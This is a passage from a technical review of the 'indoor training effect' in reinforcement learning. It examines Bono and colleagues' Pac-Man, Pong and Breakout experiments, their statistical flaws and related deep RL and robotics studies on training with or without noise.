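Both agents had the same learning rate and played the same number of training games. This may favour the clean-trained agent, because a constant learning rate of 0.05 leaves larger errors in the table when outcomes vary more. An engineer who had to train in the noisy game would try a smaller or shrinking learning rate before giving up. The experiments therefore compare the two training environments at one setting, not at the best setting for each.

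Agents that play the same number of games can also get different amounts of experience, because the table changes once per move. If noise makes Pac-Man die after 12 moves on average instead of 20, the matched agent gets 12,000 updates from its 1,000 games while the clean-trained agent gets 20,000. Noise could also lengthen games by throwing Pac-Man away from the last pellet, which would give the matched agent more experience. Bono and colleagues don't report game lengths.

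A separate question is whether 1,000 games are enough. For example, a grid with 20 open squares, one ghost and three pellets has up to 20 × 20 × 8 = 3,200 states. With two or three moves in each state, the table has about 8,000 entries. If games last 20 moves, an entry gets 2.5 updates on average, which moves it about 12% of the way from its starting value to its target. Common positions get many more updates, and some get none.

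The reward for winning also spreads slowly through such a table. If all entries start at zero, the first win raises the entry for the winning move by about 26 points, although that move is worth 519. The entry for the move before it rises by about 1 point the next time the agent makes that earlier move. The agent needs many wins before the final reward has much influence on the first moves of the game, and this takes longer if it wins less often in training.

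Bono and colleagues say the agents had converged at 1,000 games, but a flat score curve is weak evidence of that. With a fixed learning rate, the score can level off even though smaller steps would still raise it. Agents can also keep learning things that the test doesn't measure. This happened in one of Bono's own results, on v3, where the score of clean-trained agents stayed level in the clean game but kept climbing steeply in the noisy games. They were still learning something in the clean game that was useful only after a jump had put them in an unfamiliar position.

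This last result favors clean training, because a designer who stops when the clean score levels off may be giving up points in the noisy test. It also shows that the comparison depends heavily on when training stops. With ten times as many games, the matched agent might overtake the clean-trained agent or fall further behind. The published curves for Q-learning and SARSA end too early to tell.

### Conflicting descriptions of the games

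Some details differ between versions, or between the text and the captions. For example, the preprint's appendix gives fewer points for a pellet and deducts 500 points for death instead of 200. In the corridor example, this change lowers the break-even probability for the ghost from 13.6% to 9.3% and widens the gap between surviving and dying on the short route from 667 to 958 points. An agent would then need about twice as many visits to average out the variation. Anyone repeating the experiment with the wrong rewards could find an effect of a different size.

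The non-random ghost is described in at least four ways. In the text of the published paper, it follows Pac-Man. The figure captions call it a "DirectionalGhost", which in the preprint is a ghost that tends to move in a fixed direction, to the right. In the video, Bono and colleagues mention a ghost that goes mostly west, and MIT News says the ghosts were more likely to move up and down. It is therefore unclear which version of the game was used, and a ghost that hunts Pac-Man is much more dangerous than one that keeps drifting towards the same wall. The comparison between the two agents in the injected-noise experiments is still valid, however, because both face the same kind of ghost.

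A more serious problem is that *MIT News* presents this ghost as evidence that the effect occurs in realistic games. The paper's figures for these ghosts all come from tests with injected noise, which lets characters jump across the grid. The paper's only Pac-Man comparisons without injected noise involve ghosts that teleport. The evidence for an indoor-training effect in a version of Pac-Man that a player would recognise as normal is therefore weaker than the article suggests.

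Pong might have filled this gap, because a paddle that follows the ball breaks no rules, but the text and the caption in Bono and colleagues' paper contradict each other. According to the text, the winning agent trained against the random paddle and was tested against the one that follows the ball. The caption has the two paddles reversed. It is probably correct, because the captions in the preprint's appendix agree with it.

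The agent trains in the less random game only in this second version. In the middle of the grid, a random paddle makes each of its three moves with probability one third. A paddle that follows the ball with $p$ = 0.6 is much more predictable, because it makes the best move with probability 0.73 and each of the other two with probability 0.13.

However, a paddle that follows the ball is also a better player, and with $p$ = 1 it never loses. In the more likely version, the winning agent trained against a strong, predictable opponent, while the other agent trained against the weak, erratic opponent used in the test. The winning agent may have learned more because its opponent was predictable, or because a stronger opponent kept the ball in play for longer and gave it more practice. In the other version, the winning agent trained against the weaker, more random opponent and was tested against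 the stronger one. Mismatched training would still have beaten matched training, but the result would contradict the idea that the benefit comes from less randomness in training. Either way, the Pong result doesn't isolate the effect of noise, and its margin was smaller than those with injected noise.

Errors like these are common in papers with dozens of figures. They don't cast doubt on the v4 comparisons, which the text and captions describe in the same way. Checking the public code should resolve most of the errors.

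### Stated limits and later work

Bono and colleagues name two main limitations. They tested only these games, and they don't yet know whether the conclusions carry over from classical methods to deep reinforcement learning. They nevertheless expect the effect to be relevant to robots, which could learn basic skills in a simplified setting. In the video, Madan adds that there is still no way to design a training environment that uses the effect, although the experiments found cases where training in the clean game happened to work better.

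They also see a parallel in experiments by Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan with the worm *C. elegans*, where performance was best after training across different environments.

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the Pac-Man, Pong or Breakout results, or a reply to them. The closest later work tests a similar question on agents built on language models, with mixed results. In *ENVS* (2026), clean training gave a slightly higher score in a noisy test with one training method and a slightly lower one with another, while *Learning to Act under Noise* favours noisy training. A replication on the original grids would take less compute, because the games are small and the agents are tables of numbers. Running the matched agent for longer with a shrinking learning rate would test the most obvious objection to the original results.

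## Does exploration explain when clean training wins?

The matched agent beat the clean-trained agent on Pac-Man's v2 grid with a random ghost and in some of the Pong games. Bono and colleagues linked these exceptions to differences in which state-action pairs the two agents had visited during training. The clean-trained agent tended to do as well or better when both agents had visited mostly the same pairs, while the matched agent tended to win when their visits differed a lot.

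Their example, again from tennis, is a player who never faces a smash serve in training and so develops a style that can't handle one. Similarly, noise can put Pac-Man in positions for which the clean-trained agent has no useful table entry. Where both agents know the same positions, the clean-trained one may win because it could learn the rules without interference, as *MIT News* puts it.

Clean training's losses and wins need separate explanations. Clean training can lose because it misses experience that matched training provides. When the two provide similar experience, that disadvantage disappears, but something else must produce a win, such as learning targets that vary less. The explanation in Bono's thesis, that a very noisy game is too unstructured to learn from, did not involve exploration.

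### Counting the pairs that only one agent visited

Bono and colleagues sort the visited pairs into three groups. $P_{LG}$ is the percentage that both agents visited, $P_L$ the percentage that only the matched agent visited, and $P_G$ the percentage that only the clean-trained agent visited. The three add up to 100, so pairs that neither agent visited don't count. The divergence between the agents is

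$$D_{LG} = P_L + P_G$$

Suppose the matched agent visits 90 pairs and the clean-trained agent visits 70, with 60 in common. Then the matched agent alone visits 30 pairs and the clean-trained agent alone visits 10. Only one agent visits these 40 pairs, out of 100 visited in total, so the divergence is 40%. If the clean-trained agent also visits 20 of the 30 pairs it had missed, the divergence falls to 20%.

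In one Pac-Man case on the v3 grid, where clean training won, the agents shared nearly all their pairs, but they shared far fewer on v2, where it lost. Averaged over all cases, divergence was higher where the matched agent won, in both Pac-Man and Pong. The paper reports the p-value as below 0.05 in the text and below 0.001 in the figure caption. It doesn't make this comparison for Breakout.

A high divergence is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two agents trained in the same game also visit different pairs. If each has an independent 80% chance of visiting any given pair, both visit 64% of the pairs and exactly one visits 32%, which gives a divergence of 33%. If the chance is only 50%, the divergence is 67%. So a high value may just mean that 1,000 games were too few to cover the grid. Bono and colleagues also don't specify whether they compare two single agents or two groups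 of 500. This matters because in a group of 500, a pair would count even if only one agent visited it once.

### A correlation with the wrong sign

Bono and colleagues also compared divergence with the reward gap, the difference between the two agents' scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures put the cases in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong.

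The 2025 paper defines the reward gap as the clean-trained agent's score minus the matched agent's. Under that definition, a positive correlation means clean training does relatively better where the agents' visits differ more, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. The 2024 preprint by Bono and colleagues subtracts in the opposite order but has the same two numbers. If the matched agent scores 200 and the clean-trained agent 250, the gap is +50 in the paper and −50 in the preprint.

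The preprint's definition fits the conclusion and the group averages, so most likely someone reversed the definition by mistake and didn't change the numbers. If so, the numbers should be −0.43 and −0.26 under the 2025 definition. Recalculating them from the agents' scores would show whether this is right.

Even with the right sign, the relationship is modest. If the data are roughly bell-shaped and we pick two Pac-Man cases at random, the matched agent will do relatively better in the one with more divergence about 65% of the time, compared with about 59% for Pong. Correlations of this size allow many exceptions to the rule Bono and colleagues present in their video, which is to train without noise if the agents explore the same states and with noise if they don't.

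The p-value reported for Pong also doesn't fit the number of comparisons. Bono and colleagues give a p-value below 0.005 for both games, but Pong's correlation of 0.26 reaches that level only with more than 100 independent cases, and at most 64 of the 184 possible comparisons come from Pong. With 64 cases, the p-value would be about 0.04. They may have counted individual agents, or several points on each learning curve, as separate cases. Those cases would not be independent, so the true p-value would be higher than reported.

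The Pac-Man correlation is better supported, since about 40 independent cases would be enough and up to 96 comparisons are available. But all of these comparisons come from three grids. If v2 has both high divergence and some other feature that favours matched training, a correlation would appear even if exploration had no effect on the outcome.

### What a visit count leaves out

The divergence measure treats one visit and 500 visits alike. At the learning rate used here, a table entry needs about 14 visits to get halfway to its target. A pair that the matched agent visited once therefore counts as explored, although the agent has learned almost nothing about it.

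Noise probably produces many such visits. If 1,000 training games last 20 moves each and jumps occur on 4% of moves, the matched agent experiences 800 jumps. On a grid with 3,200 states, that is one jump for every four states. The agent also visits other states on its way back after a jump, but it will visit many of these extra states only a few times. The pairs that only the matched agent visited can help it in the test only if it returned to them often enough to learn what to do there.

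The measure also doesn't account for how much each pair matters. Never practising a move beside a ghost near the start of the game raises the divergence by the same amount as never practising one in a remote corner, but the first gap may make the agent lose many test games and the second may lose it none.

More basically, the sum of $P_L$ and $P_G$ doesn't show which agent visited more pairs that the other missed. Suppose 35% of the pairs were visited only by the matched agent and 5% only by the clean-trained agent. The divergence is 40%, and by Bono and colleagues' reasoning the matched agent should have the advantage. If the two percentages are swapped, the divergence is still 40%, but the clean-trained agent should have the advantage. The preprint says that in the v2 example many pairs were visited only by the matched agent, which fits the explanation. The 2025 paper says only that many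 pairs were visited by one agent or the other but not both. Bono and colleagues must have calculated both percentages to get the sum, so they could report them separately.

The most serious difficulty is that what an agent learns partly determines which pairs it visits. An agent that learns to avoid ghosts survives long enough to see positions with few pellets left, which an agent that keeps dying early never reaches. So if the matched agent learns well for any reason, it may win the test and also visit many pairs that the other agent doesn't. A pair can also be missing from the record because one bad experience led a Boltzmann agent to avoid an action, in which case its absence is a result of poor learning.

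The preprint says that differences in exploration drive the reward gap. The 2025 paper describes only an association and says that different exploration "could" be the cause, which is as much as the data support.

### When data from one game are enough for another

Researchers who study offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past moves, have a more exact way to describe missing experience. They compare how often a good policy would need each pair with how often the pair occurs in the data. The largest such ratio is the concentrability coefficient:

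$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^*(s,a)$ is the share of the optimal policy's moves that fall on the state-action pair $(s,a)$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that learning from the data is feasible when the coefficient is small. When the coefficient is infinite, because the optimal policy visits states that never occur in the data, no method can consistently improve a policy from those data alone. A stricter version, in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), requires the data to cover the pairs that any policy might visit, not just those the optimal policy visits.

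Invented figures for three pairs show how this differs from counting visits.

| State and action | Share of moves in good noisy play | Share of moves in clean training | Ratio | Raises the divergence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move along a corridor | 10% | 12% | 0.8 | no |
| Escape from a ghost after a jump | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | no |
| Move in a corner never visited in clean training | 0.01% | 0 | infinite | yes, if the matched agent visited it |

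The main concern is the escape, a pair that the agent practises about 20 times in 20,000 moves of clean training. An agent playing well in the noisy game would practise it about 400 times. The divergence measure doesn't reflect this difference because both agents have visited the pair.

The corner has an infinite ratio but hardly affects the average score. In games of 20 moves it comes up about once in 500 games, so even a mistake there that loses 700 points lowers the average by only 1.4 points. So although concentrability is a better measure than a visit count of what an agent has had the chance to learn, it can still exaggerate the harm.

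Standard coverage results also assume that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*. Their agent trains in one environment and must do well under the worst transition function in an uncertainty set around it. For each policy, they divide how often it reaches a state under the worst-case transitions by how often it does so in training. The largest such ratio over all policies, steps and states is the supremal visitation ratio. It equals 1 when the transitions are the same, which formalizes the matched agent's advantage.

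He and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, any algorithm's regret over $K$ training games grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$, where $C_{vr}$ is the ratio, so an agent needs about twice as many games when the ratio doubles. In their worst example, a state that matters in the test is so rare in training that the ratio is $2^{2A}$ for $A$ actions, or about a million for ten actions. They also built a small environment with six states, ten actions and three-step games. As they made exploration harder in training, the learned policy fell further behind the best one.

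Because He and colleagues plan for the worst case and the jumps in Pac-Man are random, their formula doesn't predict how much a clean-trained agent loses there. It does support the general worry about states that are rare in training and common in the test. Even if the agent knew every position, clean training might not win, because the agent would have learned what its moves lead to in the clean game, and the loss from that mismatch would remain.

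Whether more clean training could fill the gaps depends on where the jumps lead. Under the published formula, they lead only to states that legal moves can reach, so an agent that explored enough could visit them all in the clean game. If jumps leave the food where it is, as in the thesis's program, a jump could put Pac-Man at the far end of a corridor full of uneaten pellets. No amount of ordinary clean training would cover that state, because Pac-Man would have had to eat the pellets to get there.

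### Random starting states

An experimenter can separate missing experience from other causes by changing where the clean-trained agent starts. The test should use a case where clean training lost, such as v2 with a random ghost. The experimenter trains a matched agent, records how often it visits each state-action pair, and lists the pairs that the clean-trained agent rarely or never visits. The experimenter then trains a new agent with noise-free transitions throughout. This agent starts half its games normally and half in a state from the list, where it takes the listed action first and then plays as usual.

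He and colleagues note that a simulator bypasses the exploration problem if it lets the agent try any action in any state. The Pac-Man program should allow this, since it already lists the states and their transitions.

The choice of starting states affects how much the agent learns. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies concentrability to any sampling distribution, so it can be used to compare these choices. If the training data were spread evenly over 8,000 pairs, each pair would make up 0.0125% of the data. A pair that makes up 2% of good play would then be 160 times as common there as in the data, so even coverage wastes most of the practice. Drawing the starts in proportion to the matched agent's visits would lower this ratio for the pairs that come up often.

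Random starts can also help for reasons unrelated to the missing pairs. A game that begins with one pellet left soon reaches the 500-point reward, so the value of winning spreads through the table faster. A second clean-trained agent should therefore get the same number of random starts, at similar stages of the game, but only in states it already visits often. Games that begin halfway are also shorter, so all the agents should get the same number of table updates rather than the same number of games. The test uses the noisy game and the normal starting position for every agent.

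If missing experience caused the loss, the agent with the new starting states should catch up with the matched agent or overtake it, while the second clean-trained agent stays behind. If both improve equally, the benefit comes from the random starts themselves. If neither improves, the more likely cause is that noise changes which moves are best, and practising more positions under the clean rules can't fix that.

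The reverse experiment is possible on v3, where clean training won and the agents shared nearly all their pairs. The experimenter can let the clean-trained agent visit some of those pairs but block its updates there. If coverage matters as Bono and colleagues suggest, the agent's lead should shrink as the experimenter blocks more pairs, and shrink fastest when those pairs come up often in the noisy test.

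## Does the effect appear in deep reinforcement learning and robotics?

Most agents in the Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout experiments looked up each state in a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which also produces outputs for states the agent has never visited. This could help an agent trained in the clean game, because it would have some basis for acting after a jump to an unfamiliar state. It could also hurt the agent, because the network may rely on regularities of the clean game that noise destroys. Bono and colleagues tested deep Q-learning only in an appendix, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other questions. Much of it dates from 2015 to 2022, and several studies have no matched agent.

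### A walking robot with four kinds of noise

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the comparison that Bono and colleagues made. Their main example is Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking. They trained it with PPO, an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small, cautious steps. Some agents trained in the standard simulator without noise, and others trained with noise at a level of 0.2. There were four kinds:

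- Observation noise adds a random number to what the sensors report.
- Action noise adds a random number to the motor commands.
- Environment noise gives the robot's mass, the wind, the friction and gravity new values at every time step.
- Domain variation draws those values once per trial and then keeps them fixed.

All but the observation noise change the transition function.

For each training condition, Zhao and colleagues trained 12 policies from different random seeds and averaged each one's score over 20 test runs. The matched agents are in the last column.

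| Kind of noise | Clean test, clean-trained | Clean test, noise-trained | Noisy test, clean-trained | Noisy test, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3,724 | 3,683 | 2,522 | 3,036 |
| Action | 3,679 | 3,597 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Environment | 3,756 | 3,762 | 3,134 | 3,225 |
| Domain variation | 3,725 | 3,418 | 3,229 | 2,985 |

Zhao and colleagues found that matched training clearly helped against observation and action noise. With action noise, the matched agent scored 45% higher than the clean-trained one. They found no clear benefit from matching for environment noise or domain variation, and under domain variation the clean-trained agent scored 243 points higher.

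The clean-trained policies' 243-point lead is weak evidence for an indoor-training effect. If the printed margins of error are standard deviations across the 12 policies, the difference has a standard error of about 180 points, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 620-point lead for clean training to a 140-point lead for matched training. Reliably detecting a real 243-point difference would take about 55 policies of each type.

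The two clean-test columns help explain why matching usually won. With observation, action and environment noise, the noise-trained agents were within about 2% of the clean-trained ones in the noise-free test. The noise had barely harmed their learning, so clean training had almost no advantage to offset the mismatch. The physics noise may have been too mild to harm learning, because gusts of wind that change at every step largely cancel out over a stride. PPO also learned from batches of 2,048 steps, which averages out more of the noise than updating a table entry after every move.

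How long an agent trains also matters, and its score in the clean environment is a poor guide to when training should stop. When an agent was trained with PPO on Walker2d without noise, its score in varied tests rose at first and later fell, while its training score was still improving. In Bono's thesis, Pac-Man agents trained without noise kept improving in noisy games after their clean score had levelled off.

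### Two balancing tasks where clean training won

Zhao and colleagues also trained PPO with observation noise on four other tasks. For each task they added up the test scores over a range of noise levels.

| Task | Trained without noise | Trained with observation noise |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 966 | 1,456 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 593 | 582 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 1,030 | 1,787 |
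| Pole on a cart | 130 | 54 |
| Double pole on a cart | 923 | 161 |

The clean-trained agents did far better on both balancing tasks. On the double pole, the noise-trained agents seem not to have learned to balance. Even with exact sensors, they scored 313 under environment noise, compared with 7,495 for the clean-trained agents. In the same kind of test on the single pole, they scored 775, compared with 995 for the clean-trained agents, so most of them could probably balance when their sensors were exact. Zhao and colleagues warn that noise during training, especially in the observations, can make learning fail on some tasks.

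This is what the indoor-training effect would look like in deep reinforcement learning, but the match with the Pac-Man result is loose because the noise hides the state instead of changing what happens next. The agents trained at one noise level, but their scores combine tests at several, so training and test conditions were not always matched. The clean-trained agents also coped badly with noisy sensors, scoring 130 on the single pole, compared with 995 with noisy physics. An engineer would probably have started with weaker noise and raised it later.

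With domain variation, the summed scores favour matching on all five tasks. HalfCheetah's score doubled, from 1,871 to 3,748. On Walker2d the matched agent was ahead by 2,233 to 2,114, so the clean-trained agent's lead at noise level 0.2 did not hold over the whole range. (HalfCheetah's two noise-trained scores under environment noise are identical to Hopper's, down to the decimal, and are probably a copying error.)

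### An experiment that ran the comparison without printing it

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) used six simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or driving a weak car up a hill. Each task had three versions. In the fixed version, masses, lengths and forces kept their default values. In the random version, the simulator drew them from a range around the defaults at the start of each episode. The extreme version used values outside that range. Each agent trained in one version for 15,000 episodes and was then tested in all three.

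The comparison of interest is between agents trained in the fixed version and agents trained in the random one, both tested in the random version. Packer and colleagues print the score of the second group, the matched agents. They combine the score of the first group with two others in a geometric mean:

$$g = \sqrt[3]{F_R \times F_E \times R_E}$$

Here $F_R$ and $F_E$ are the success rates of fixed-trained agents in the random and extreme versions, and $R_E$ is the success rate of random-trained agents in the extreme version. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, $F_R$ must be at least $g^3/100^2$. For PPO on the car task, $g$ is 90.2%, so $F_R$ is between 73% and 100%. The matched agent succeeded in 84% of episodes, so the fixed-trained agent could have done better or worse. This bound does not show that fixed training won in any case where the agents had learned the task.

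The missing scores would not show how common the effect is, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand to make clean training do badly. They wanted a policy trained in the fixed version to struggle in the random one and fail in the extreme one. In one respect, they were fairer to the matched agent than the Pac-Man experiments were, because they tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each training version.

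They also found signs of the opposite effect, with agents trained with variation sometimes beating fixed-trained agents in the fixed version. In most cases, the extra randomness seemed to stabilise training. With one type of network, PPO never succeeded at the pendulum task when trained and tested with fixed physics, but succeeded in 32% of episodes when the physics was random in both training and testing. Variation can reduce the learning error, as with the A3C agents of Rajan and colleagues, which may have explored more because of noise.

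### Sticky actions in Atari games

The usual Atari benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, runs the original console games in an emulator. Hausknecht and Stone report in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that many games got their random numbers from a generator that advanced on every frame, even during the title screen. A human player's delay before starting made the sequence unpredictable. A program has no such delay, so in the emulator the same actions lead to the same game every time. An agent can then score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen.

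Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed sticky actions to prevent this. At each step, the emulator ignores the agent's new choice $a_t$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

The recommended probability of repeating the last executed action is 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, it takes effect at once 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time and later still 6% of the time. If the state includes the last executed action, this is noise in the transition function. It is gentler than replacing the agent's action with a random one, because an agent that can predict when a repeated action would be dangerous can switch beforehand. In Q*bert, for example,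 it can stop pressing a direction just before it reaches the edge of the pyramid.

Machado and colleagues trained and tested agents on five games, once with sticky actions and once without. They did not test how agents trained without sticky actions perform with them. If sticky actions never raise a policy's score, such an agent would score no higher with them than without them. It could therefore beat the matched agent, which was trained and tested with sticky actions, by at most the difference between the two reported scores.

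| Game | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions | Largest possible lead for clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,501 | 3,123 | 12% |
| Beam Rider | 4,687 | 4,552 | 3% |
| Freeway | 32.2 | 31.6 | 2% |
| Seaquest | 1,397 | 1,431 | none |
| Space Invaders | 673 | 687 | none |

For a version of SARSA with hand-designed screen features, the largest possible lead for clean training is 24%, in Space Invaders. These limits are rough because the scores come from games the agents played while still learning. They suggest that sticky actions harm DQN's learning too little for clean training to help much.

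Hausknecht and Stone tested agents across conditions, and Machado and colleagues reproduce their results. They evolved neural networks over many generations and tested them on 61 games. One set of networks evolved in deterministic games and the other in games with random disturbances. The networks trained without noise did better without it, but much worse with even mild noise, whether a random delay at the start, random actions or repeated actions.

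The difference from Pac-Man may come from what "clean" means in each game. The ghosts in clean Pac-Man still move at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Clean Breakout has no such randomness, but a table-based agent looks up its move from the current state, so it can't play blindly from memory either. A deterministic training environment is riskier for an agent that can learn a sequence.

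### Agents that fail at easier games

Another group of Atari experiments includes matched agents but changes the games in a different direction. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered the emulator's memory during play, for example to stop enemies from appearing. They trained PPO agents on the original games and on the variants, with three runs of each, and tested both on the variants.

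| Variant | Trained on the original | Trained on the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing with one arm | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Frostbite, ice floes don't move | 265 | 991 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders without shields | 496 | 1,181 |
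| Donkey Kong without barrels | 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo without enemies | 0 | 0 |

The matched agent won seven times and tied twice, but most of these variants are easier than the original games. The unmatched agents therefore mostly trained with hazards that were absent at test time, which is the reverse of indoor training. Studying the indoor-training effect in these games would require training on a variant and testing on the original, for example training on Freeway with all cars at the same speed and testing in normal traffic. The changes are also systematic and add no randomness.

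The two ties show a danger of simplifying the training environment. Human players scored 50,000 points when they played Donkey Kong without barrels, while agents that trained on that variant scored nothing. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents never reached the end of the level in training, so they never received the reward for it. In the original game, agents averaged 3,480 points. Removing a hazard can also remove the small rewards that an agent learns from.

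*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 17 games and more algorithms. IMPALA, one of the more robust algorithms, lost over half its score on 10 of 15 simplified games. About 130 people, who had practised the originals for 10 to 15 minutes, improved on 13 of the 15. None of the agents in the main results trained on the variants, so those results can't show whether matched training would have done better.

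All of these agents trained with sticky actions at 0.25, but they still depended on details of the original games, because noise in training protects an agent only against the kinds of change that the noise produces. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can locate the ball by watching that paddle. Sticky actions don't affect this relationship, and an agent that relies on it fails when the computer's paddle stands still.

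### A robot that trained without physics

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) report the best-known robotics result that resembles the indoor-training effect. They taught three models of four-legged robot to find their way through buildings. A neural network chose a speed and direction once per second, and a separate controller moved the legs. In the detailed simulator, the controller drove the joints 240 times per second and the program calculated every contact with the ground. The simple simulator just moved the robot to where the chosen speed and direction would take it in one second.

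Agents trained in the simple simulator did better even when the test used detailed physics. With the robot A1, for example, they reached the goal in 62% of episodes, against 24% for agents trained with detailed physics. The second group's training did not quite match the test, because the test used a better leg controller that was too slow for training. Truong and colleagues therefore ran another test with the training controller, and the agents from the simple simulator again did better, except in one case with A1.

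Three things could have caused this result, and only one of them is related to the indoor-training effect.

The simple simulator's largest advantage is probably speed. In one comparison, agents practiced for 500 million steps in three days in the simple simulator and 50 million in seven days in the detailed one, so the simple simulator provided about 23 times as many steps per day. The Pac-Man agents all played the same number of games, so none had this advantage. Speed matters to an engineer with a fixed budget, but the advantage would disappear if the detailed simulator ran equally fast.

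Fidelity also mattered, because agents that trained with detailed physics learned the peculiarities of their simulator. When A1 agents moved from one detailed simulator to another, their success rate fell from 50% to 22%, although both use the same physics engine. The simple simulator had no such peculiarities. The problem resembles memorising a deterministic game, except that here the more realistic environment caused it.

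This comparison varied the detail of the physics, not its randomness. Truong and colleagues tested noise separately on a real robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. They measured the difference between commanded and actual speed 6,000 times and added random errors of the same size to the simple simulator. Agents trained without this noise reached the goal in all 15 real runs, as did agents trained with it. But the noise raised path efficiency, which compares the robot's route with the shortest one, from about 83% to 88% or 89%. So matching the noise in training to the real robot's helped slightly.

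Agents from the detailed simulators succeeded in only 40% and about 67% of the real runs. These agents weren't matched to the test, because Spot's own leg controller is secret, so no simulator could copy it. Truong and colleagues also limit their advice to tasks such as navigation. A robot can't learn to walk or handle objects in a simulator that leaves out contact forces.

### Randomised simulators

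Many robotics researchers do the reverse and make training more varied. In domain randomisation, an agent trains across many simulators with randomly chosen properties, so that its policy tolerates differences between them. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used this method to teach a robot arm to push an object to a chosen place. The arm trained only in simulation but did about as well in reality as in simulation, and it tolerated large errors in the simulator's calibration.

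In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used automatic domain randomisation, which generates simulated training environments of steadily increasing difficulty. Agents with a memory showed signs of adapting to the real hand while they were using it. An agent can only learn to adapt like this if its training environments differ from each other.

The variation can be simple. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) compared several methods on a range of real robot tasks and found that pushing the simulated robot with random forces worked as well as randomising the simulator's physics or using networks that adapt during the task.

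None of these three studies has a matched agent, because all the training took place in simulation and the test was on a real robot. They also address a different problem from Bono and colleagues' study. A real arm has a particular weight and friction that the engineer doesn't know exactly, and randomisation guards against a wrong guess. Bono and colleagues' matched agent trains with the same kind of noise as in the test and still learns badly from it. Random variation in training can therefore help a robot cope with unknown physics and still harm learning in a case like theirs.

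### When training changes the odds

Another way to make training easier is to keep every hazard but show it less often. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied how this affects the learned policy. In one task, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't see which. It gets 3 points for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. In the test, the apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing the apple averages 2.1 points and always choosing the banana averages 3.

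The apple becomes the better choice when its probability exceeds 10/13, or about 77%. If the training environment raised that probability to 80%, a perfect learner would choose the apple and earn 30% less in the test than it could have. Such a change matters only if the agent can't observe the hidden fact in time. If a sign showed which fruit was correct, the odds wouldn't affect the best policy.

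Matched training also did poorly. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels earned only about 1 of 3 possible points, mainly because they rarely got through all the rooms, which required kicking open locked doors. Jiang and colleagues got the best results by choosing levels whose number of rooms suited the agent's current ability, while keeping the probability that the apple was correct at 70%. Agents did worst when the selection method could also control which fruit was correct. An easier training environment therefore helped, as long as it didn't change the odds of each fruit being correct.

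The second task is closer to the question of clean training. A simulated racing car drives on tracks where invisible patches of ice cover about 6% of the road on average. One selection method favoured tracks with less ice, because agents could score more on them. Its agents averaged 543 points in the test, compared with 581 for agents that trained on randomly drawn tracks with the test's share of ice. With 10 runs each, that gap is only a little larger than its standard error. A better control used the same selection method but redrew the ice with the same probability as in the test. Those agents scored 618, a lead of more than three standard errors.

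Jiang and colleagues also found a way for an agent to practise on ice more often without becoming too cautious. While the agent drives on an icy track, a second simulator redraws the ice using the test's odds, given what the agent has experienced so far. The agent learns from what happens in the second simulator. This method scored 616 in the normal test. With ice on 40% of the road, it scored 195, while the version that only kept the odds matched scored 75. An agent can therefore practise some situations more often than they occur in the test and still learn the test's odds.

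### How rare the direct comparison is

A direct comparison needs one agent trained in a clean environment and another trained in an environment that matches the test. The two training environments should differ only in noise, and both agents should get the same amount of training and the same noisy test. Of the work discussed here, only the DQN appendix of Bono and colleagues and the experiments of Zhao and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions with reinforcement learning. Hausknecht and Stone made a similar comparison with evolved networks, and Jiang and colleagues compared training with less ice to training with the right amount. More recent experiments don't necessarily meet the conditions. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained without noise and tested with it had no significant advantage over ordinary methods, but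 the noise levels differed between conditions.

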